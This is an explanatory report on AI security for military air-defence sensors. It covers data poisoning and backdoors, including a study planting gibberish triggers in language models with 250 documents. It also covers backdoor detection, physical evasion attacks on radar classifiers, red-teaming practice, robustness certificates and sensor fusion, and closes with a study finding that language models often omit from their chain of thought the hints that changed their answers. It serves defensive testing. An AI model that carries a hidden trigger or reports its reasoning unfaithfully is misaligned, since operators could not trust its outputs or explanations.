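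Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights. By altering some training documents, they tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 altered documents but worked with 250, even in the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In a later stage of training, the team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and again the number of altered examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

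Other kinds of models fall between these two. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs worked every time after 1% of its training images were altered.

| Model | Training data altered | Backdoor success | Effect on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle detector | 20% of images | 5–10% | F1 falls from 95% to 88–92% |
| Military vehicle detector | 40% of images | 35–52% | F1 falls from 94–95% to 62–77% |
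| Radio signal classifier | 5% of signals | About 95% | Designed to be small |
| Photograph classifier | 1% of images | 100% | Accuracy within 2 points of a clean model |
| Language model | 250 documents | Reliable gibberish | Normal text without the trigger |

Much of the conflict comes from measuring tampered data as a share in one case and as a number in the other. A fifth of the Dutch dataset is fewer than 300 images, which is close to 250 documents. That many wrong labels make up a large share of a small dataset and do visible damage, while 250 bad documents are hard to notice among billions of words. The Dutch team never varied the amount of clean data, so their results can't show whether the number or the share of wrong labels matters for a detector.

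The tasks differ too. A fixed phrase is the same every time, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. A detector has to find each object as well as name it, and the patch was partly transparent and sometimes only 10 pixels wide. But the same method had fooled a detector 76% of the time on a larger civilian dataset with 30% of the images altered. Liezenga and colleagues warn that the stealthier attacks already used on image classifiers would be much more dangerous if adapted to detectors.

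The Dutch result offers a programme little reassurance because it shows only that one attack was weak on one small dataset. The language model result doesn't prove that 250 recordings would corrupt a radar classifier, either. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, did not check whether backdoors planted in early training would survive later safety training, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The missing experiment is to plant the same 250 altered recordings in radar datasets of increasing size and see whether the backdoor still works.

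### Checking the data before training

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has handled it. Digital signing makes the record hard to forge. The supplier computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole dataset, and signs it. The developer computes the hash again before training and stops if the two differ. Changing a single label changes the hash, so the check catches almost any alteration made after signing, including images replaced on an expired web domain.

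Signing a file does not detect data that were already bad. If a contractor labels missiles as birds and then signs the file, the signature is valid. It is also valid for an accurate recording of a signal that the enemy altered before transmitting it. Signing therefore narrows the search for the source of bad data to the people and sensors that first produce the data, and someone still has to check the content at that stage.

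To catch wrong labels, Singha and colleagues propose comparing each recording with the 250 most similar ones and trusting its label only if it matches most of theirs. Their dataset had 1,775 recordings of each gesture. The method would be less safe for a class with only 200 missiles, because if an attacker changed most of those labels, the false ones would outnumber the true ones and pass the check.

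Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to look for patches. It uses a network, trained on ordinary photographs, that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs strange patterns less accurately than familiar scenes, so AutoDetect flags any image with an unusually large error in one small area. The team measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military images with patches 25 pixels wide, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

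AutoDetect did little better than guessing on patches of 10 or 15 pixels. That is a concern because, when Liezenga and colleagues altered 30% of the images, the 10-pixel patch was the most successful, at 39%, though they doubt that such small patches could do much harm. They also added every patch digitally, so nobody knows how AutoDetect would do with a real patch on a tank. AutoDetect isn't designed to find changed labels or faint changes spread over a whole image.

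Half the images in that evaluation were altered, far more than a careful attacker would risk. On one civilian dataset, AutoDetect correctly classified 95% of images as clean or altered. Suppose it did equally well on both kinds, and an attacker had altered 100 images out of 10,000. It would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 clean ones. Discarding all 590 might be acceptable for pictures of trucks, but a team with only 200 missile recordings would want someone to check the flagged ones before discarding any.

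A filter that misses some bad data can still be useful, since 100 poisoned documents failed where 250 succeeded, but an attacker who expects a filter can add more. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method that compares training images with a set of verified ones, and tests it on four clean-label backdoors that each altered 1% of the data. After cleaning, the backdoors still worked 13% to 46% of the time. A rival method suppressed three of the four more strongly, but its models classified only about half of normal images correctly. In air defence, a backdoor that works 46% of the time would let nearly half of the marked missiles through.

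### Checking the finished model

Buyers of a trained model may never see its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find out whether testers could detect a backdoor by examining the model alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and other test teams trained large collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Researchers then submitted detectors, which the test teams ran on models the researchers had never seen.

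The two approaches that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that, when made to many different inputs, pushes the model towards the same wrong answer. Such a change should be hard to find in a clean model, but a backdoored model has one built in.

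The scores below show how well trigger inversion separated backdoored models from clean ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Models under test | Best score |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four early rounds | 0.91–0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors are encouraging because armed forces use similar models on drone video. But the teams developed their backdoor detectors using sets of clean and backdoored example models. One set contained 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. A missile defence programme has one classifier and no such set, unless it pays to train the extra models. The teams adapted most of their methods to work with less data, but Reese and colleagues still list working with limited data as a problem for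 further research. The research programme covered images, text, simulated games and computer security, but not radar.

Detectors also did poorly on models unlike those they were built for. Some that did well in one image round failed in the rounds before and after it. The perfect score on language models was for detecting backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, though. Missing unreliable backdoors still matters for defence, because an enemy who fires twenty missiles may be satisfied with a trigger that hides half of them.

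False alarms occur because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A network that identifies a vehicle by the ground beneath it has this kind of fault, and an enemy who discovered it could exploit it without tampering with the training data. A tester who finds such a fault may not be able to tell whether it came from sabotage or bad data, but has good reason to reject the model either way.

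Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. In a TrojAI test that compared three removal methods on traffic-sign classifiers, the best method cut the backdoors' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on normal images at 96%. Simply removing suspicious weights left the backdoors working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy to 71%. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. It is safer to train a new model on data known to be clean, but to do that a programme needs a record of which data went into the old one. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software acquisition rules don't require such a record.

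## Can an enemy deceive the sensors, and does combining them help?

An enemy who never tampered with the training data can still change what the sensors pick up during an attack. The four main ways to do this cause failures at different points in the engagement chain.

In evasion, the enemy alters how an object appears so that a trained model misses or misclassifies it. The radar still receives a true echo, and the error occurs in the model. Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals, such as invented tracks or false positions, and would mislead hand-written software as easily as a neural network. Jamming drowns real echoes in noise, so the radar detects less. A decoy is a real object built to resemble something else. The US Miniature Air-Launched Decoy imitates the radar echoes of aircraft such as the B-52 bomber to distract and overload air defences, according to *Adversarial AI Concerns in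 Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025).

The same equipment can serve more than one purpose. A metal reflector standing alone in a field is a decoy, but one fixed to a tank may cause a classifier to mistake the tank for a truck.

Each method needs its own measurement. For evasion, testers compare recall on the same objects with and without the alteration. For jamming, they measure how detection range shrinks as the jammer's power rises. For spoofing, they count the false tracks that reach the crew. For decoys, they count the interceptors the defenders waste and the real missiles that get through meanwhile.

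### Why a small change can flip a classifier

Evasion can work with very small changes because a classifier adds up many inputs. For example, a simple classifier might take radar images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. One missile image scores 1.0. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2.0. The new score is −1.0, so there is no alarm, even though each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range.

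Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is √10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02, which is a hundredth as large. A classifier can therefore pass every test with noisy data and still fail against a deliberately chosen change. A neural network is more complicated than a single sum, but for small changes to a given image it often behaves much like one. Ordinary training doesn't remove the weakness, because natural recordings almost never contain thousands of small changes that all shift the result in the same direction.

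### What the radar studies found

Recent studies of evasion against radar have used simulated signals or edited images. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated an enemy who places corner reflectors on and around a parked vehicle. A corner reflector is a set of metal plates at right angles that sends radar waves back towards their source, making a bright spot in the image. The team used the MSTAR vehicle images and calculated how the reflectors would look from each direction. Earlier studies assumed the enemy knew where the radar would be, but here a single layout had to work from any side. The fooling rate is the share of images in which the network named the wrong vehicle with the reflectors added.

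| What the simulated enemy had | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, optimised layout | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors, random layout | 7.4% |
| Four reflectors, layout optimised from a few widely spaced views | 37.0% |
| Three reflectors, optimised layout | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised layout | 82.2% |
| One reflector, radar's direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, radar's direction known exactly | Up to 99.2% |

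The random layouts are the most useful comparison, because the radar could see those reflectors from just as many directions. Their extra bright spots alone fooled the network only 7.4% of the time, so most of the effect came from the choice of layout. A test team that scattered reflectors at random would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about nine. The 99.2% is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because the researchers scored each layout behind that figure on the same image they had used to design it.

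All of these figures come from a simulation. It ignored the parts of the vehicle that would hide a reflector from the radar, and the echoes that would bounce between the reflectors and the hull. It also assumed exact placement, although some of the calculated positions might obstruct moving parts or optical sensors. A layout also loses some of its effect once the vehicle moves against its background. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on an imaging radar. The choice of MSTAR may also have made the networks easier to fool. Shaya found that networks trained on it can identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, so a bright spot on the ground may confuse them more than it would a network that relied on the vehicle itself.

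In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) edited radar images of ships, adding a patch that weakens each ship's echo in a calculated pattern. On 100 test images, the patch raised the share of ships the detector missed from 4.0% to 41.3%, and raised false alarms from about one in every 23 images to one per image. It lowered a standard detection score that combines precision and recall from about 97 to 37.

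The patch is meant to represent a signal a jammer could transmit, but the team never transmitted one. It placed each patch using the ship's true position in the image. It compared the patch with three earlier kinds of patch, but not with simply dimming the ship by the same amount. Some of the missed ships may have been too faint to find, which would make the effect closer to ordinary jamming than to evasion. A control like the random reflector layouts would have settled this.

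The third study concerns a different component, the neural network that some radars use to recognise what kind of jamming they face. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology added small disturbances to simulated jamming signals so that such a network would misidentify them. They tried every pairing of nine networks, designing the disturbance on one and testing it on another. On average, their method succeeded 10.36% more often than the best earlier one. This figure compares attacks, so a defender can't learn from it how often a given radar would fail.

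The study is more realistic than the ship experiment in one respect, because it simulates how a receiver distorts signals. Real receivers add noise and timing errors, and their filtering can erase a small disturbance. Xing and colleagues report that the disturbance survived these distortions, but their simulation leaves out whatever its designers didn't know about the real receiver.

### What the enemy has to know

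A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who can't do that either has to design the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

Experts disagree about whether a real enemy could know enough about a model to deceive it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) found that existing research covers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, which the usual protections on US Air Force systems would make unlikely. Singh cites a 2022 report by RAND, a US research organisation, that judged such attacks operationally infeasible because they require detailed knowledge of the system.

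The radar studies weaken this argument, because some of their attacks transferred to models they were not designed against. Reflector layouts that Lemeire and colleagues designed against their main network fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled the main network. Layouts designed against other networks transferred less well. The ship patch also worked on five detectors that Zhang and colleagues had not used to design it, though all five belong to the same family of models. Lemeire and colleagues note that attacks may transfer less well when the two models were trained on different data. That would be normal in war, since an enemy rarely has the defender's training recordings. To copy the reflector attack, an enemy would also need good estimates of the radar's technical specifications.

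A simpler way for an enemy to learn about a model is to capture it. Singh points out that armed forces expect to lose aircraft and drones in war, and any model running on board is lost with them. Testers should assume a white-box attacker for a drone that might crash intact behind enemy lines, but they may be justified in assuming a black-box attacker for a classifier that never leaves a guarded command post, at least until there is evidence of a leak. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which would presumably stay out of use until a war so that an enemy could not study them beforehand.

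An attacker who knows the model may still fail to fool it outdoors. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with altered stop signs, but under well-controlled conditions. DARPA's *SABER*, a web page from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. The lack of a demonstration is weak reassurance, because the same page says there is little ability to test deployed systems against such attacks.

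### How red teams test for deception

The National Academies recommend research on two scenarios for red teams, the groups that play the enemy. In one, the enemy uses only camouflage, concealment and similar means, and never breaks into the defender's computers. In the other, the enemy also tries to break in. The committee expects break-ins to remain the main route to AI components, so it would be a mistake to test only against deceptive patterns and leave the data link unprotected. Evasion still needs attention because a firewall can't stop the enemy from disguising a truck by attaching metal to it.

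A red team's result is hard to interpret without knowing what the team knew about the system. If the team failed to hide a missile from the classifier, the classifier may be robust, or the team may have had only two days and no access to the model. Testers can separate these explanations by repeating the exercise, giving the team more access each time, from none up to the full weights, and reporting the classifier's recall at each level.

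Tests also need adaptive attacks, which the red team designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a developer adds a filter that removes unusual bright spots from radar images. Attacks designed before the filter existed will probably fail, and the developer can report a large improvement. A red team that knows about the filter would look for changes that pass through it, and recall might fall back to its old level. The same caution applies to adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data to teach the model to classify them correctly. The National Academies found that defences built against known attacks do not work against new ones, and that greater robustness often comes with lower performance.

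The statistics of failure-free trials don't apply to this kind of test, because an enemy searches for a case that fails instead of picking cases at random. If a red team tries 299 evasions and all of them fail, the result mainly shows how hard the team searched, though a single success would prove that a weakness exists.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing shows whether an attack still works when it passes through the real equipment. Testers start by editing recorded data, which is inexpensive and lets them try thousands of variations. They then feed the most effective ones as signals into the real receiver, including its filters and computer. If an attack still works, it justifies the cost of building a physical object and placing it on a test range. Measuring recall at each stage shows where an attack loses its effect. A red team that tests only digital files may report attacks that would fail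 in the real receiver, and it will miss any weaknesses in the receiver itself.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems, one mainly on defences and one on attacks. Because most defences worked only against particular attacks, the defensive programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), sought ones that would hold against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, its researchers released a testbed named Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors. Armory lets researchers test a defence against known attacks, then alter the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). This makes results repeatable, but beating every attack in a library does not show that a defence can withstand an adaptive one.

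GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's summary of the programme lists tools and training material but gives no figure for how much recall any defence preserves. An air defence programme can test its classifier with GARD's tools but can't cite GARD as evidence that the classifier is safe.

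SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team for military AI that can serve as an example for others. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where an enemy could interfere, from the scene in front of the sensor to the database of training images.

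DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes plans for two nine-month exercises, with four experiments in each. In one exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. The experiments will cover four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and the team must consider effects on several sensors at once. These conditions are closer to what testers of an air defence system need than those in the radar studies.

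The measure of success is less satisfactory. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The goal is to raise R by 20% by the third experiment and 40% by the fourth. Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C are all 0.6, so that R is 1.67. If the team then halves its preparation time, R rises to 2.0. It has met the 20% target without slowing the vehicle any further. Speed and cost do matter to a real enemy, but a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will arrive needs P on its own. For the drone, Bastian's slides enter the mission failure rate as the performance under attack. Taken literally, a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score.

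SABER is still under way. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The public record contains plans and contract awards but no measured results. Results may not be made public, because the programme works at the Secret level and DARPA must approve any publication. SABER covers vehicles and drones, so its findings will apply more directly to interceptor drones than to a ground-based missile classifier.

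### What a robustness certificate covers

Red teams can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. Certified robustness methods can, within limits, and the most widely used one for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the original image can change only a small share of those answers, because the noise already alters the image by much more.

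The size of change that the vote can withstand is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. This share must be more than half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts p into a number of standard deviations. The label stays the same if the total change to the image is smaller than R, where the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

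Suppose σ is 0.25 and testers have established that at least 90% of noisy copies get the label "missile". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. In the 10,000-pixel image from earlier, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 1.0. That is about three times the certified radius, so the certificate wouldn't cover even this faint change. A reflector that brightened ten pixels by 0.8 each would give a distance of 2.5, about eight times the radius.

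Certifying a larger radius takes many runs of the network, because testers can only estimate p from a sample. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, they can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.93%. This gives a radius of 0.8, still short of 1.0, after 10,000 runs on a single image. Adding more noise increases the radius only as long as the network can still recognise the missile through it. The National Academies describe the same difficulties for certification in general. Methods that work tend to apply to restricted cases, reduce performance and need a great deal of computation. The committee notes progress on certificates against patches, which cover any change inside one limited area. These would suit a sticker on a vehicle better than reflectors spread around it.

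Certificates of this kind don't cover decoys. They guarantee that the label won't change when the image changes slightly, but a decoy gives the radar a completely different image. If the classifier labels a decoy "missile", the certificate only guarantees that the label will stay the same after small alterations to that image. A wrong label can therefore have a large certified radius.

### What a second sensor adds

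One way to counter deception is to add a different kind of sensor, since a reflector that confuses a radar may not affect an infrared camera. This helps less if the sensors make the same mistakes.

In the early-warning example, a real attack occurred once in ten years on average and a single sensor produced about 100 false alarms a year, so only one alarm in 1,000 was real. Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, and let the system raise an alarm only when both agree. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks, so together they confirm 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.098, a year. If their errors are independent, the second sensor repeats one in 10,000 of the first one's false alarms, which leaves 0.01 a year. The chance that an alarm is real becomes

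0.098 / (0.098 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

This is a huge improvement, but it relies on independence. Suppose 1% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second, such as sunlight reflecting off the same cloud. One shared false alarm a year then gets through, and the chance falls to

0.098 / (0.098 + 1 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

The pair is still far better than one sensor, but ten out of eleven alarms are false again.

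Showing that the two sensors' false alarms are independent takes a long time. For at least half of the alarms to be real, no more than about one false alarm in 1,140 could be shared. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to collect about 3,400 false alarms from the first sensor, none of them repeated by the second, and that would take 34 years. They could collect false alarms faster by lowering the alarm thresholds, but faint events may have different causes from strong ones. Looking directly for shared causes makes more sense. Both sensors might use the same training data, software library or clock, or send their reports over the same communication line. An enemy can also create a shared cause, for instance with a decoy that is both hot and bright on radar.

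### Hiding an attack and faking one

The rule for combining the sensors determines which kind of deception becomes harder. The table uses the same two sensors and assumes independent errors.

| Rule for an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms a year | To hide an attack, the enemy must defeat | To fake an attack, the enemy must deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 99% | 100 | That sensor | That sensor |
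| Both sensors agree | 98% | 0.01 | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.99% | 200 | Both sensors | Either sensor |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects well against spoofing but makes evasion easier, because an enemy who can blind the infrared sensor doesn't also have to defeat the radar. Accepting a report from either sensor makes evasion harder and spoofing easier. The claim that fusion protects against deception is incomplete unless it specifies the type of deception and the rule for combining the sensors' reports.

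Real fusion software usually weights the evidence from each sensor instead of following a strict rule, and it may ignore a sensor it detects as jammed. That prevents jamming from hiding the attack, but the system then depends on the remaining sensor, which the enemy can spoof. Testers should therefore attack the sensors together as well as one at a time.

When a neural network combines the sensor data, even its developers may not know how much it relies on each sensor. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% with radar and camera together, 94% with the camera alone and 40% with the radar alone. The radar adds little, so a smear on the camera lens would remove most of the classifier's ability. Testers can easily find this dependence by switching off each sensor in turn.

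Attacking each sensor in turn is a harder version of the same test. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars. It applies eight simulated attacks to camera images and three to radar data from real drives, without using knowledge of the model, and measures how much worse the fusion software becomes at detecting objects and judging their distance. Testers can adjust the strength of each attack to look for the point at which the sensor not under attack stops compensating. The method would suit an air defence classifier, but tests on recorded data can't include a radar's response to an attack, and a real radar might detect something odd and scan again.

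### Matching tracks between sensors

Fusion can also fail when every sensor reports correctly, because the software may match reports of different objects. It usually treats two reports as coming from the same object if they are close enough, given the sensors' known errors.

Suppose two radars each measure a missile's position along one line with a standard error of 100 metres. The difference between their reports then has a standard error of √(100² + 100²), or 141 metres. If the software matches reports that lie within 424 metres of each other, or three standard errors, it will almost always match two reports of the same missile. But if two missiles fly 300 metres apart and each radar picks up a different one, the software will also match those reports about 81% of the time, and the crew will see one missile instead of two.

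A tighter limit reduces that error but causes another, as the table shows. The last column assumes that one radar points 0.1° away from the direction its software records, which shifts its reported positions by about 350 metres at a range of 200 kilometres.

| Matching limit | Two missiles shown as one | One missile shown as two | One missile shown as two, with a 0.1° pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|
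| 424 metres | 81% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 283 metres | 45% | 5% | 68% |

No limit works well in all three columns. The software can improve on these figures by comparing speeds and headings and watching the tracks for longer, but a crew facing a fast missile can't wait long. The pointing error causes the most mistakes with single missiles, and no test of either radar's classifier would reveal it. An enemy could cause a similar shift by spoofing the satellite navigation signals that a mobile radar uses to find its own position.

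Testers need to measure these errors separately from detection, because a fused system that detects every missile in single-target trials may still show a crew three missiles when there are five. They can fly several targets in close formation, record their true positions with independent instruments, and count how often the fused picture shows too few or too many objects. They should then repeat the flights with one radar slightly misaligned, with one jammed, and with decoys between the targets.

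## What must the system explain, and do explanations help operators?

Explainability is how far people can understand why a system gave an output. US, British, NATO and Indian texts on military AI all call for it in some form, but none of the public ones sets a minimum score. When a fused sensor picture shows three missiles instead of five, the crew can't tell from the screen that the software has merged some of them. An explanation of how the software arrived at three might make the crew more cautious.

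### Who needs the explanation

Under the US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, testers evaluate a model's interpretability. They also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the whole system's actions, both across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. Prediction is harder outside the envelope because the crew has little experience of the system there and the test scores no longer apply.

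The manual also makes traceability, one of the US military's five ethical principles for AI, part of the evaluation. Traceability means that the relevant staff understand the technology and how to develop and operate it, and can audit the methods, data sources and design documents. An investigator needs such records to find out why a battery fired on an airliner, but they don't help a gunner who has 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

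The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires each project to identify the groups that deal with the system and work out how much each needs to understand. These groups may include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. *The UK's AI Principles*, from a guidance website for defence projects, adds decision-makers to the list. But the directive accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people can understand. It puts tested performance first: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems."

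NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" commits members to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", without specifying to whom. The alliance's 2024 strategy restates the principle. India uses the term "transparency", including in a submission to the United Nations. According to IndiaAI, a government website, India's framework and its guidelines are meant for developers and evaluators. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) finds that India's defence AI has no explicit, enforceable rules, so a developer who ignored the principle might face no penalty.

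| Text | What it asks for | Who needs the explanation | Public pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manual, interpretability | Users can interpret and predict what the system does | Operators, with testers judging the result | None |
| US principle, traceability | Understanding of the technology, and records people can audit | Developers, testers, commanders and investigators | None |
| UK directive | Understanding suited to each group | Everyone who deals with the system | None |
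| NATO principle | "Appropriately understandable" AI | Not specified | None |
| India's framework | Transparency | Developers and evaluators | None |

The British directive requires clear performance targets for reliability, but not for understanding. Its second part is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, so it could contain a threshold for understanding.

A programme could set its own pass mark for a test in which a crew sees recorded tracks and predicts, before each result appears, whether the classifier will be right. The crew's overall score would be misleading, just as the classifier's accuracy is. In the earlier test of 10,000 tracks, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time, so a crew that always predicted a correct answer would also score 98.8% without understanding anything. A better measure is how many of the 20 missed missiles and 98 false alarms the crew predicted.

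### Five ways to explain one radar alarm

Suppose a radar tracks an object flying at 250 metres per second, 40 metres above the sea, and a neural network gives it a score of 0.92 for "missile".

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the score. In a simple version, the software replaces one input at a time with a typical value and records how far the score falls. If replacing the altitude lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.55 and replacing the speed lowers it to 0.80, altitude gets 0.37 and speed gets 0.12. For a radar image, the result is usually a heat map that marks the most important areas. Attribution becomes less clear when inputs work together. If the network uses speed only for low-flying objects, replacing the altitude also removes the effect of speed, and altitude gets credit for both.

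The software can instead show the training tracks that the network treats as most similar to the new one. A crew that sees two cruise missiles and a business jet on a low approach learns what the network might be confusing. However, the network may treat the tracks as similar because they share the background noise of one test range.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the network's answer. For instance, the network might have labelled an object "aircraft" if the object had been flying at 180 metres. People find counterfactuals easy to use, but the smallest change that works is often useless to them. Deliberately changing every pixel by 1% can change a classifier's answer, so an unrestricted search may return faint speckle. Developers have to limit the search to changes that could really happen, such as a different altitude.

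An inherently readable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few named factors, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Its calculation is the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent the model. But nobody can write a short rule that recognises a missile from raw radar pixels, so a readable model may be less accurate. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes an attempt to make a neural network for radar target recognition more readable by separating out its features.

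A calibrated confidence score doesn't explain why the system raised an alarm, but it shows the crew how often such alarms are right. A score is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 alarms marked 90% are real. Testers can check this by grouping alarms by score and counting how many in each group are real. By this standard, the US Air Force's missile-finding program was badly overconfident.

Even a well-calibrated score becomes too high when threats become rarer. In the test, 200 of the 10,000 tracks were missiles, and an alarm marked 90% had odds of 9 to 1 of being real. In the quiet week, only 20 of 10,000 tracks were missiles. That cuts the odds about tenfold, to 0.88 to 1, so the same alarm is real only 47% of the time. The screen would still show 90% unless someone corrected the score.

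### How testers check an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a study of how language models cite their sources, notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness and test it in several ways.

One way to test an explanation is to delete what it marks as important. If a heat map is faithful, blacking out its brightest areas should lower the network's confidence much more than blacking out random areas of the same size. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines two versions of this test on classifiers of satellite and aerial images. In the first, testers remove groups of pixels and calculate how closely the change in the prediction correlates with the importance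 assigned to each group. In the second, they divide the image into segments, remove the most important first, and measure how fast the confidence falls. Both can give unreliable results. If testers remove only a few pixels, the prediction may hardly change, leaving too little variation for a useful correlation. If they remove many, the image no longer resembles the training data, and the confidence may fall for that reason alone.

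In a randomisation check, testers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and produce the heat map again. This removes everything the network learned, so the map should change completely. If it looks much the same, it never depended on that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods failed this check, and that their maps resembled the output of a program that traces edges. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong areas.

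A stricter test uses a network with a known fault. Testers add a bright mark to one corner of every tank image in the training data and confirm that the trained network relies on it. They then check whether the explanation highlights that corner. This shows whether an explanation method can find a shortcut, although a method that finds an obvious mark may still miss a subtle one.

These tests are necessary because people tend to accept explanations that match their own reasoning. An analyst identifies a tank by looking at the tank, so a heat map centred on the tank looks right. Shaya's experiments showed that neural networks that classify radar images can rely heavily on the ground around a vehicle. In that case, a heat map that left out the ground would hide the fault and reassure the analyst. Asking operators whether an explanation seems sensible therefore measures only its plausibility.

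### Can a language model report its own reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If such a model read intelligence reports for a fusion system, an officer would find its chain of thought easier to follow than any heat map, and also easier to believe.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and added hints, such as a suggestion of which answer the user favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. In an earlier study that Young cites, it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

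Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged hints about the user's preference only 53.9% of the time. An officer in a command post might type that a track looks like a decoy and get an agreeing answer with several technical reasons. On these figures, about half the time the officer could not tell from the text that the remark had changed the answer.

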